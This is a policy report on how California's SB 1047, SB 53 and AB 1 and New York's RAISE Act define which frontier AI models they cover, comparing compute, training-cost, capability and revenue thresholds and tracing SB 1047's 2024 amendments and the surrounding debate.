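# Compute, cost and capability criteria in California and New York frontier AI bills

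## What does a frontier AI law need to define, and what kinds of test can it use?

A frontier AI law places safety duties on the companies building the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The United States has no such federal law, and California and New York have been writing their own since 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and SB 53 in 2025, which he signed. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and a heavily rewritten version replaced it in March 2026. In December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would tighten SB 53.

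*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine American and international frameworks and finds the same four measures in all of them: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it, assesses the risks of its models and takes steps to reduce them. The frameworks differ much more in which developers and models those duties cover.

### Trigger, duties and harm

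A frontier AI law needs to define a trigger, duties and a harm. The trigger is the test that decides whether the law covers a model or developer. The duties are what a covered developer must do. The harm is the event those duties are meant to prevent.

SB 1047, in the final text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), had separate provisions for which models it covered, what their developers had to do and what counted as a "critical harm". It defined a "covered model" by the computing power used to train it and the cost of that computing power. Before training a covered model, a developer had to put in place cybersecurity protections, a means of shutting the model down and a written safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass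 casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

Under either law, a developer's duties depend on whether its model passes the trigger, not on whether the model could cause the large harms the law describes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first passed, sets the harm figures at death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lowers the number of people to more than 50, the same as in SB 53. A developer whose model passes the trigger has duties even if the model turns out to be harmless, while a developer whose dangerous model falls short of it has none under the act.

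Capability can matter a great deal in a law that doesn't use it to decide who is covered. The amended RAISE Act gives large developers a duty to set thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to explain how they apply those thresholds. Whether capability should also decide who is covered is more contested.

### Training compute and the figure of 10^26

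Most of these triggers start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Training uses a very large body of data to repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training a larger model or using more data takes more operations. One operation is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers usually store numbers with a decimal point. The laws also count operations on whole numbers.

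The figure 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, is a total number of operations, like the distance on a car's odometer. Engineers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. The two are easy to confuse, and CSIS expands the term as operations per second when it describes the state bills.

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, sets separate reporting thresholds for total computation and computing speed. The reporting duty applies to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and separately to any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). A cluster running at exactly that speed would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold for models. Real clusters would take longer because they run below their theoretical maximum.

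Writing about SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, the law firm Foley & Lardner named Google's Gemini Ultra as the largest training run to date, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, half the bill's compute threshold. The firm knew of no model above the threshold but expected developers to cross it within a year.

The state bills took the number from the executive order, where it played a modest role. The order mainly targeted what it called a "dual-use foundation model", and much of that definition concerned what a model could do. A model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was making it substantially easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. Companies developing such models had to tell the federal government about their training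 plans, security measures and safety test results.

A company cannot be sure from that definition whether it has to report, so the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and keep them up to date. The 10^26 figure applied only until the Secretary did so. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the interim figure was 10^23, a thousand times lower, so the order's drafters evidently did not think one number suited every kind of model. AGORA's page on the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, now lists it as defunct, but the 10^26 figure appears in SB 1047, SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act.

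### Four kinds of test

The California and New York drafters have used four kinds of test, based on compute, training cost, capability and company size. The tests differ in who can know the result and when.

**Compute.** Under the amended RAISE Act, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because a run of that size requires planning the hardware in advance. The act relies on this by covering a person who has "initiated" training and "intends" to use that much compute. The developer can track the exact total in its own records during the run. Later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and other material modifications also count towards the total, so a model that began below the threshold may end up above it. Most outsiders have to take the developer's word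 for the total, but a company that rents out the machines can see how much compute its customers use. SB 1047 would have required such companies to keep records on customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model.

**Training cost.** A cost test converts the amount of compute into dollars. SB 1047's final text set the threshold at more than $100 million, based on average cloud-computing prices when training started. A company that owns its chips has to work out what renting the same computing power would have cost. Salaries and data do not count. The developer can estimate the figure before training from the planned compute and current prices, then finalize it once the amount of compute used is known. The bill left the calculation to the developer, provided it was reasonable. Foley & Lardner estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, or 10^18 operations per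 dollar. If the price halved, the same run would cost about $50 million and the bill would not cover it.

**Capability.** A capability test decides coverage by what a model can do. The clearest example is in an early version of SB 1047. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a staff analysis from spring 2024, the bill then also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to have "similar performance capabilities as assessed by commonly used benchmarks" to one above the compute line. A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing models. A developer can measure a model's score after training, or partway through if it tests unfinished versions. Before that, it can only forecast the score. But anyone with access to the finished model can run the benchmark, so an outsider can check the result more easily than a compute total. The federal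 definition of a dual-use model also uses a capability test, but it concerns performance at particular dangerous tasks rather than general ability.

A test of company size doesn't require examining any model. The amended RAISE Act treats a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The company knows this figure before a training run begins, and others can check it if the company publishes its accounts. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up whose revenue for the year passes $500 million in June 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

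In New York and in SB 53, a revenue test added to the compute test sorts developers into two tiers. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53, developers over both thresholds must publish a full safety framework and a report on each model they release, while those over only the compute threshold publish just a high-level report. AB 1 would instead measure size by spending, reserving its strongest requirements for companies that put more than $100 million a year into frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

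When a law uses two tests, its coverage depends on whether a model must meet both or only one, as well as on the thresholds. An early version of SB 1047 covered models that met the compute test *or* had equivalent capability, so the capability test widened coverage. The final version required 10^26 operations *and* a cost of $100 million, which excluded models that met only the compute test. A bill can also let an agency reset a threshold later, as SB 1047 would have done for the compute figure from 2027. The $100 million figure would have changed only with inflation.

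### How the text changes on the way to becoming law

The definitions in these bills changed repeatedly, so a statement about what a bill covers needs a date. A California bill starts in either the Senate (SB) or the Assembly (AB). It goes through policy committees, a fiscal committee and a vote of the full house, then through much the same process in the other house. Both houses can amend it along the way, and each amendment produces a complete new text. *Bill Texts* (2024), from the bill tracker LegiScan, lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 between 20 March and 22 August 2024. The legislature sent the final version to Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

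A bill can change substantially late in the legislative process. Assembly amendments of 5 September 2025 added the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as the law is formally known, to SB 53, according to the legislature's floor analysis. Governor Newsom approved the bill 24 days later, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

As the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* explains, New York adds a letter to a bill's number each time the legislature amends it. S6953-B, the RAISE Act as passed, is therefore the second amended version. The state can also change a bill after both houses have passed it through a chapter amendment, in which the governor agrees to sign the bill on condition that the legislature later passes a second bill changing it. According to *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), an explainer from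 the open-government advocacy group Reinvent Albany, the second bill has its own number, the negotiations are closed to the public, and the agreement is informal and has no legal force. The original text is the law until the governor signs the second bill.

Some chapter amendments fix a wrong cross-reference, some move a threshold, and some change a bill's central provisions. In 2022, for example, Hochul agreed to sign a bill letting the state comptroller review certain contracts above $85,000 once lawmakers agreed to raise the threshold to $125,000. Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, calculated that Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate. They also found that lawmakers choosing between an amendment and a veto often take the amendment because they can still say that their bill passed.

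Two quite different texts are called the RAISE Act, so the table below lists them separately. Governor Hochul signed the first on 19 December 2025, with a memo that described the agreed changes and included the words "on the basis of this agreement", quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers introduced the second bill on 6 January 2026, and she signed it on 27 March. It replaced the whole of the original article. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) observes that the new article closely tracks California's law.

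AB 1 is still early in the legislative process, and the session that will consider it starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. The table's compute figure for the bill comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its text (Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*).

| Bill | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (final text, August 2024) | Model trained with over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or a sufficiently large fine-tune of such a model | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
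| SB 53, California (2025) | Model trained with over 10^26 operations; fuller duties if the developer has over $500 million in annual revenue | Signed 29 September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York (as passed, June 2025) | Developer that has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models | Signed 19 December 2025; since replaced |
| RAISE Act, New York (as amended, March 2026) | Model trained with over 10^26 operations; fuller duties if the developer has over $500 million in annual revenue | Signed 27 March 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027 |
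| AB 1, California (introduced 7 December 2026) | Model trained with over 10^25 operations; fuller duties if the developer spends over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development | Pending |

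## How did SB 1047 first define a covered model, and what did its equivalent-capability clause do?

From February to May 2024, SB 1047 covered a model if its training compute exceeded a threshold of 10^26 operations. The equivalent-capability clause also covered a model trained with less compute if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform about as well as a model over the threshold. According to LegiScan, the bill went through six versions in those months, and the wording of both the threshold and the clause changed.

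### The wording from February to May

As introduced by Senator Scott Wiener on 7 February, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered a model likely to have "similar performance" on benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Industry best practice and standard-setting organizations were to determine how to apply this test. The bill also covered a model that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability, so a single low score would not exempt it.

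The February text did not specify which model to use as the standard of comparison. It could have been a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, or whichever model was state of the art at the time of the comparison. These two readings were nearly equivalent in 2024 but would differ greatly by 2030.

Amendments of 20 March settled the point by rewriting the clause, which appears in the 8 April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The new clause covered a model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Performance was to be judged by the benchmarks generally used to measure the overall ability of leading foundation models. The amendments removed the reference to standard-setting organizations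 and the paragraph about a low score on one benchmark.

The March text still had "in 2024" in the compute test as well as in the equivalent-capability clause. Under a literal reading, a model trained in 2025 with ten times the threshold compute would not have met that test. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the drafters had left the words in the compute test by mistake. The 8 April text removed them from that test and kept them in the equivalent-capability clause, where they set the standard of comparison.

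| Text | Compute test | Equivalent-capability clause | Way out of most duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10^26 operations "in 2024" | Similar benchmark performance, or similar general capability despite a low score on one benchmark | Positive safety determination, which the developer must consider before training |
| 20 March | Unchanged | Performance similar to or greater than that of a 2024 model trained with over 10^26 operations | Same, with protection for good-faith errors |
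| 8 April | Over 10^26 operations in any year | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 16 April to 16 May | Unchanged | Unchanged | Limited duty exemption, which the developer may claim |

The committee's summary describes a model that developers can expect to perform similarly, but the March clause itself concerned a model trained with a "quantity of computing power sufficiently large" to produce that expectation. On a strict reading, the clause was a second compute threshold with no stated number, and the number would depend on how much performance a given amount of compute could produce at the time.

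### Why the drafters needed more than a fixed number

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, through better model designs, data and training methods. If 10^26 operations marked the frontier in 2024, a later developer could reach the same performance with fewer operations and stay outside a law that relied only on that fixed threshold.

In effect, the clause lowered the compute threshold as training methods became more efficient. If methods are *k* times as efficient as they were in 2024, a model trained with *C* operations performs roughly like a 2024 model trained with *C* × *k* operations. The clause therefore covered the model once *C* reached 10^26 ÷ *k*. When *k* is 4, for example, the threshold is 2.5 × 10^25 operations. This is a simplification, because a new method may help a great deal on one benchmark and hardly at all on another.

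The equivalent-capability clause could only widen the definition. A model had to meet just one of the two tests, so any model trained with more than 10^26 operations was covered, however poorly it performed.

The falling threshold would also have affected cloud companies, which had to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. If the threshold had been fixed, they could have compared a customer's usage with 10^26 operations, but under the equivalent-capability clause they would have needed their own estimate of how little compute was now enough.

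### Hazardous capability and the limited duty exemption

The equivalent-capability clause measured general ability, which is an imperfect indicator of how dangerous a model is. A model can match the best systems of 2024 at mathematics and programming and still be unable to help someone build a weapon. The bill therefore had another capability test, which determined how many duties a covered model's developer had.

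That test used the term "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use the model to enable one of four kinds of harm: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause $500 million of damage, $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human, and threats of comparable severity. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

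The harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without access to "a covered model", which meant any covered model, not just the one being assessed. Otherwise, the second company to release a dangerous model could have argued that its model added nothing, because criminals already had the first one.

In the February text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to allow a margin for safety and consider what others might do to the model after training, such as giving it tools, training it further or removing its safeguards.

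A developer could reach a positive safety determination in two ways. Before training, it could show that its model would do worse, on every relevant benchmark, than a model that already had such a determination or a non-covered model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. By 8 April, the bill also required that the new model's general capability be no greater than the comparison model's. Alternatively, the developer could train the model under precautions and then test it. The precautions were largely those of the final bill and included a written safety protocol, which had to describe the tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them and specify which results would count as sufficient. The tests had to include attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous abilities.

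If the developer could make the determination, it certified the basis for it to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Certifications made before training were under penalty of perjury. If the developer could not make the determination, it had to put safeguards in place before release, certify its compliance every year, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

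On 16 April the determination became a "limited duty exemption". The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which marks the changes, kept the same standard of proof but replaced "shall" with "may", so a developer could ignore the exemption and carry out the duties instead. The new name was also more accurate, since the exemption reduced a model's duties without any official finding that the model was safe.

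The two capability tests made the 10^26 threshold more like a presumption than a boundary. A model below it could be covered if it performed well, and a model above it could be exempted from most of the duties if its developer had good grounds to think it harmless. The 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) relaxed the standard for this exemption to "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full certainty. Later that month, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed eliminating the exemption.

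### A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026

If the May 2024 text had become law, a model trained from scratch with 3 × 10^25 operations in early 2026 and released later that year would have used 30% of the 10^26-operation threshold, so the compute test would not have covered it. The equivalent-capability clause might have, because the model would have matched the 2024 standard if the company's methods were about 3.3 times as efficient as those of 2024.

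If efficiency doubled every year, two years would bring a fourfold gain. The run would then be equivalent to 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 2024 efficiency, and the clause would cover the model. If efficiency grew by half each year, the gain would be 2.25-fold and the run would be equivalent to about 6.8 × 10^25 operations, a third short of the standard. But the clause required only "similar" performance, and benchmark scores tend to rise slowly as compute grows, so a third less compute might lower the model's scores by a few points. The text did not specify how large a difference still counted as similar.

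The company would need to determine whether the clause covered its model before training started, because the precautions had to be in place by then. It would first have to find out how a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations performed. If someone had trained such a model and published its scores, the company could use those. If not, it would have to extrapolate from smaller models using scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between compute and performance. Foley & Lardner still knew of no model over the threshold in the summer of 2024, so the drafters may have been writing a standard that no existing model could supply.

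Even a real model over the threshold might be a poor standard, because a badly run project could use 10^26 operations and produce something mediocre. If that model set the standard, the clause would cover far more later models. The sensible reading is that the clause referred to a competent training run using 2024 methods, although the drafters did not write that in.

The clause also didn't specify which benchmarks to use. It fixed the comparison model at 2024, but left open whether the benchmarks had to be those common in 2024 or in 2026. In spring 2024 an obvious candidate was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Old benchmarks stop being informative once good models answer nearly every question correctly, because a strong model and a merely decent one then get almost the same score. Newer benchmarks separate them better, but the 2024 model may never have been tested on them,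 and the company could test it only if its owner still offered access.

The company would still have to forecast its own model's scores, probably by training small versions and extrapolating. If the forecast met or exceeded the 2024 standard, the model would be covered and the company could look for an exemption. Comparing it with an uncovered model would rarely help, because a model covered for its high performance will seldom score below one that is not covered. The company would need a stronger model that already had an exemption. One might well exist by 2026, since a model at the 2024 level would be some way behind the frontier. However, the company's model would have to score lower on every relevant benchmark, so one unexpectedly good result could rule out an exemption by comparison. The company would then have to train under the precautions and seek the exemption through testing.

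If the forecast was below the standard, the company would train the model without any of these duties and might discover only afterward that the forecast was wrong. The bill protected a developer that made a good-faith error about the exemption if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. That rule did not mention errors about whether the model was covered, so for those the company would have to argue that its forecast had been reasonable. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. At Foley & Lardner's 2024 estimate of 10^18 operations per dollar, the computing for this model would cost $30 million, which alone would expose the company to a penalty of up to $3 million.

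This all assumes that the company trained its model from scratch. The spring texts put the main duties on developers of "nonderivative" models and did not limit how much further training a derivative could have. A company that heavily trained another developer's freely available model could have argued that the result was a derivative and that the duties did not apply to it. The 5 June text closed most of this gap: a model no longer counted as a derivative if fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training compute.

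### The dispute in spring 2024

The bill attracted little attention at first. Mowshowitz, in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, described a burst of strong objections on Twitter and Substack later in the spring. The bill's co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The tech industry group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations opposed it. Scott Alexander, in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, recalled people saying that the bill would ban open-source AI, or all AI, and concluded that it was a pretty good bill that others had misrepresented. The objections to the equivalent-capability clause were more serious than these claims.

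In February, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that the bill applied to start-ups as well as large corporations, because the clause covered any model that reached the same performance, whatever its compute budget. Wiener had described the bill as applying "only to the largest models, not startups". Mowshowitz quoted both in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* and sided with Wiener. He counted at most three existing models that could plausibly qualify, namely GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude. He thought that no model with openly available weights came close, and that Meta and the French developer Mistral might be the next companies that had to worry.

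This was persuasive as a description of early 2024 but incomplete as a reply to Ball, because the clause existed to deal with later years. Mowshowitz also took the February text to mean models as good as the current state of the art, which would keep the group of covered developers small, since few companies are at the frontier at any one time. A month later the drafters chose the other reading and fixed the standard at 2024 levels, so Ball's point grew stronger as training methods improved.

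Neil Chilson, another critic, called the clause anti-competitive and argued that it was meant to stop a company with a smaller but equally good model from having lower compliance costs than its large rivals. The structure of the bill suggests a simpler explanation. If the drafters cared about compute as a sign of what a model could do, exempting a model that could do the same things with less compute would have been odd. Chilson was still right about the effect, because a developer that trained such a model more efficiently would have saved money on computing but still had to comply with the law.

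Supporters as well as opponents had concerns about the choice of benchmarks. Mowshowitz thought the February definition was clear enough because it concerned general capability, so no single score would decide whether a model was covered. He also suggested that developers of open models could stop tuning them to do well on benchmarks if doing so made them covered. But he worried about the use of benchmarks in the exemption. A developer could leave out relevant training data so that its model scored worse, or compare it with an older model whose scores were inflated. Benchmarks might also fail to measure what mattered. These worries also apply to the trigger, since a company could avoid the law by making its model look weak on the tests that determine coverage. Most companies also want customers, which gives them a reason to make their models look strong, and this would have limited the problem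 without removing it.

Critics also objected that developers could not know enough before training. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, which quotes the June wording, complained that companies had to certify a model's safety before they had begun testing it, and could face perjury if they were wrong. That misdescribes the exemption. Mowshowitz had pointed out in February that the determination before training was an escape clause. A company that could not make it was free to train under precautions and test afterwards, and the change from "shall" to "may" in April removed any doubt about this. Perjury also requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an honest mistake would not be perjury.

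Mowshowitz, who broadly supported the bill, raised a better version of the objection when he asked how a developer would know before training how its model would score. A developer could wait for test results before claiming an exemption, but it had to know whether the law applied before training, because the first duties began then. It could apply the compute test using its own training plans, but the equivalent-capability clause required it to forecast the model's performance, which was hardest for models close to the threshold.

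The fixed 2024 standard drew the most lasting criticism. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports concerns that the clause would "ensnare smaller models" over time. If efficiency doubled every year, the compute needed to match the 2024 standard would fall from 10^26 operations to 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026 and about 1.6 × 10^24 in 2030. At Foley & Lardner's 2024 prices, the cost would fall from $100 million to $25 million and then about $1.6 million, and cheaper chips would reduce it further. By then, the law would cover university laboratories and small firms, though it was written for a handful of wealthy companies.

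The argument for accepting this is that a model's danger does not depend on what it cost to train. If a model at the 2024 standard could help someone kill large numbers of people, it could still do so once small firms could afford to build it, and many more firms would then be able to. If models at that level turned out to be harmless, the exemption was meant to cover them. Once one developer had obtained it, developers of weaker models could rely on a comparison with that developer's model. The argument therefore depends heavily on how easy the exemption would have been to get. Even with the comparison, a small firm would have had to predict its model's scores on every relevant benchmark and certify its reasoning under penalty of perjury.

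On 5 June the drafters replaced the equivalent-capability clause with a cost floor, rather than comparing each model with the frontier of its own year or periodically reviewing the 2024 standard. The yearly comparison would have kept small firms outside the law, but it would also have released models because better ones had appeared, including models that were dangerous when new and had not become safer.

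## Why did a $100 million cost floor replace the equivalent-capability clause?

Senator Wiener added the cost floor to reassure start-ups, academics and open-source developers that SB 1047 would not apply to them. They couldn't be sure of this under the equivalent-capability clause, because the compute needed to match a 2024 model kept falling and nobody could say when a small company's model would be covered. With the cost floor, a company could compare a dollar figure with its own budget.

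The bill changed on 5 June 2024, two weeks after the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1. Until then, it covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* one that should perform about as well. The 5 June version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), removed the second alternative. It kept the 10^26 threshold but also required the computing power to cost more than $100 million, at "average market prices of cloud compute as reasonably assessed by the developer".

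The drafters overlooked the change's effect on the limited duty exemption, which still allowed a developer to compare its model with a safer one on all benchmarks "relevant under" the definition of a covered model, even though that definition no longer mentioned any benchmarks. The mistake lasted until 20 June, when the Assembly removed the exemption. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed the removal, reasoning that the bill treated models above a certain amount of compute as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely.

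In just over two weeks, the bill lost both the capability test that extended its coverage to smaller models and the one that exempted larger models.

### The pressure to narrow the bill

Wiener had signalled the change in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), dated 20 May. He wrote that he was considering amendments to the definition of a covered model and had met people from start-ups, universities and the open-source community. Some of them worried that the existing language could burden smaller developers and academic researchers. He described the models in scope, including those with similar capabilities, as "today costing over $100 million dollars", and the amendment made that cost a legal requirement.

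Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reports that trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed the bill since February, and that start-ups and their investors became much louder in May. The critics included the AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta and IBM, and partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, called the proposal "troubling" and feared that it would concentrate the technology in a few big companies. Governor Newsom had also recently signalled that he would veto a bill that over-regulated AI, so Wiener had reason to show that his bill was narrow.

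Wiener announced the cost floor at a town hall on 30 May. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Ari Kagan, who spoke for the co-sponsor Economic Security California Action, described the target as a very small number of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

The sponsors could present this as a clarification because they thought the two figures described the same models. In a statement reproduced by the Assembly committee, Encode Justice, another co-sponsor, wrote that models above 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million to develop and did not yet publicly exist. If so, the floor excluded hardly anyone in 2024. Whether it would exclude anyone later depended on the price of compute.

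The floor also spared developers from having to forecast benchmark scores, and cloud companies from having to estimate how little compute was now enough to train a model of equivalent capability. However, the new test could not identify a cheaply trained model that was as capable as an expensive one.

### How the compute threshold and the cost floor interact

Because a model had to pass both tests, the effective threshold was whichever of the two required more compute. If the market price of one operation is *p* dollars, then $100 million buys 10^8 ÷ *p* operations. The bill therefore covered a model trained with more than

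max(10^26, 10^8 ÷ *p*) operations.

The $100 million floor equals the existing compute threshold of 10^26 operations when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. Foley & Lardner estimated that price for 2024, so on its figures the drafters had set the floor almost exactly at the threshold. If compute became cheaper after that, the floor would be the stricter test.

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so the effect is easier to see in hourly prices. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use for training because they perform many operations at once. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip in 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format. Large training runs typically perform useful operations at about 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 per second.

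At that speed, one GPU performs 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations in an hour. A run of 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18), or about 69 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million, which is above the floor. At $1.44 an hour, it costs $100 million, and below that price the bill does not cover it.

| Rental price per GPU-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Effective threshold |
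|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 | 2.88 × 10^26 |

This can happen even if rental prices don't fall. If a new chip does twice as much useful work per hour, the cost floor becomes the binding test at prices below $2.88 an hour instead of $1.44, so a developer renting such chips at $2 could use up to 1.44 × 10^26 operations before the bill covered its model. A developer that managed to train mostly in 8-bit would also get more operations for its $100 million, because an H100 can perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones and the bill counted all operations alike.

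By one estimate, the $100 million floor was already harder to meet than the 10^26-operation threshold when Wiener introduced it. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* cites a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. At the lower price, a model would need about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach the floor, while at the A100 price the effective threshold would stay at 10^26.

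Clark's two figures also show how much depended on the word "average". The bill did not specify which chips to average over, or whether to use advertised hourly rates or the lower prices that large customers negotiate. Two developers with identical runs of 10^26 operations could have defensibly reached opposite conclusions about whether the law covered them. A developer that concluded it was not covered would not have had to file an explanation, so the attorney general might never have seen its calculation.

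Under the final text, the maximum civil penalty for a first violation was 10% of the market cost of the computing power. A low estimate of that cost would therefore have helped a developer stay outside the law or, if that failed, reduce the penalty.

The drafters did remove one uncertainty about which prices to use. The June 5 text used prices "at the time of training", which could mean any point in a run lasting months. The next version used prices at the start of training, so a developer could work out the cost before training began, and a later fall in prices would not release it from its duties partway through.

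### Mowshowitz's case that the floor weakened the bill

Mowshowitz called the amendment "The Big Flip" and thought it severely weakened the bill. He expected the market cost of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million within the year, after which the compute threshold would no longer matter. "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further," he wrote. MultiState reported the same complaint from other supporters of regulation, who thought limiting the bill to the largest and best-funded developers would shorten its useful life.

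He argues that as compute gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, and as training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. The original clause had offset the second trend. Without it, both trends made uncovered models more powerful.

Suppose that a dollar bought 10^18 operations in 2024, that the price of an operation halves every two years, and that training efficiency doubles every year. In 2026, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 operations, each as effective as four in 2024. A developer spending just under $100 million could train a model equivalent to a 2024 model trained with about 8 × 10^26 operations, and the law would not cover the new model. By 2028, the equivalent would be about 6.4 × 10^27 operations. Under the spring text, coverage would have begun at the equivalent of 10^26 operations in both years.

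These rates are only illustrative, but they help separate the effects of the two changes. If the drafters had deleted the clause without adding a floor, the largest uncovered model in 2026 would have been equivalent to one trained with 4 × 10^26 operations in 2024, and adding the floor doubled that figure.

Keeping the clause alongside the floor would not have prevented this. The clause mattered only for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and once a dollar buys more than 10^18 operations, every such model costs less than $100 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, the clause could still have covered models between 7.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, but at $1.44 it would have covered none. A cost floor was therefore close to incompatible with a clause meant to cover efficient small models. To protect small companies and keep the clause, the drafters would have had to measure something other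 than each model's cost, such as company size.

Mowshowitz also gave the best reason to think the change might do little harm, which was that the biggest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model. Anyone spending less would be behind them, and could have claimed an exemption under the old text by pointing to a stronger model that already had one. In that case, the floor saved the smaller developer some paperwork and made little difference to safety.

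That holds only while the stronger models are harmless enough to qualify for an exemption. Once leading models could help someone build a biological weapon, they would no longer qualify, and a developer a year or two behind could not rely on them for comparison. If that developer's own model had the same dangerous ability, the spring text would have required safeguards before release, while the June text required nothing if the compute cost $99 million. The floor therefore mattered most once models with dangerous capabilities could be trained for less than $100 million.

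He did welcome the political effect. Many opponents still claimed after the amendment that the bill would affect academics or small businesses, but he wrote that nobody could honestly say so, because the bill did not apply to anyone spending much less than $100 million on a single model.

### Why the opposition continued

Wiener (2024) replied to Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator in a letter of 1 July that the bill did not cover start-ups, because it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered on 2 August that the floor was "largely meaningless". The firm argued that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely had training costs above $100 million, and that several of the start-ups it funded had raised well over that amount to pay for training.

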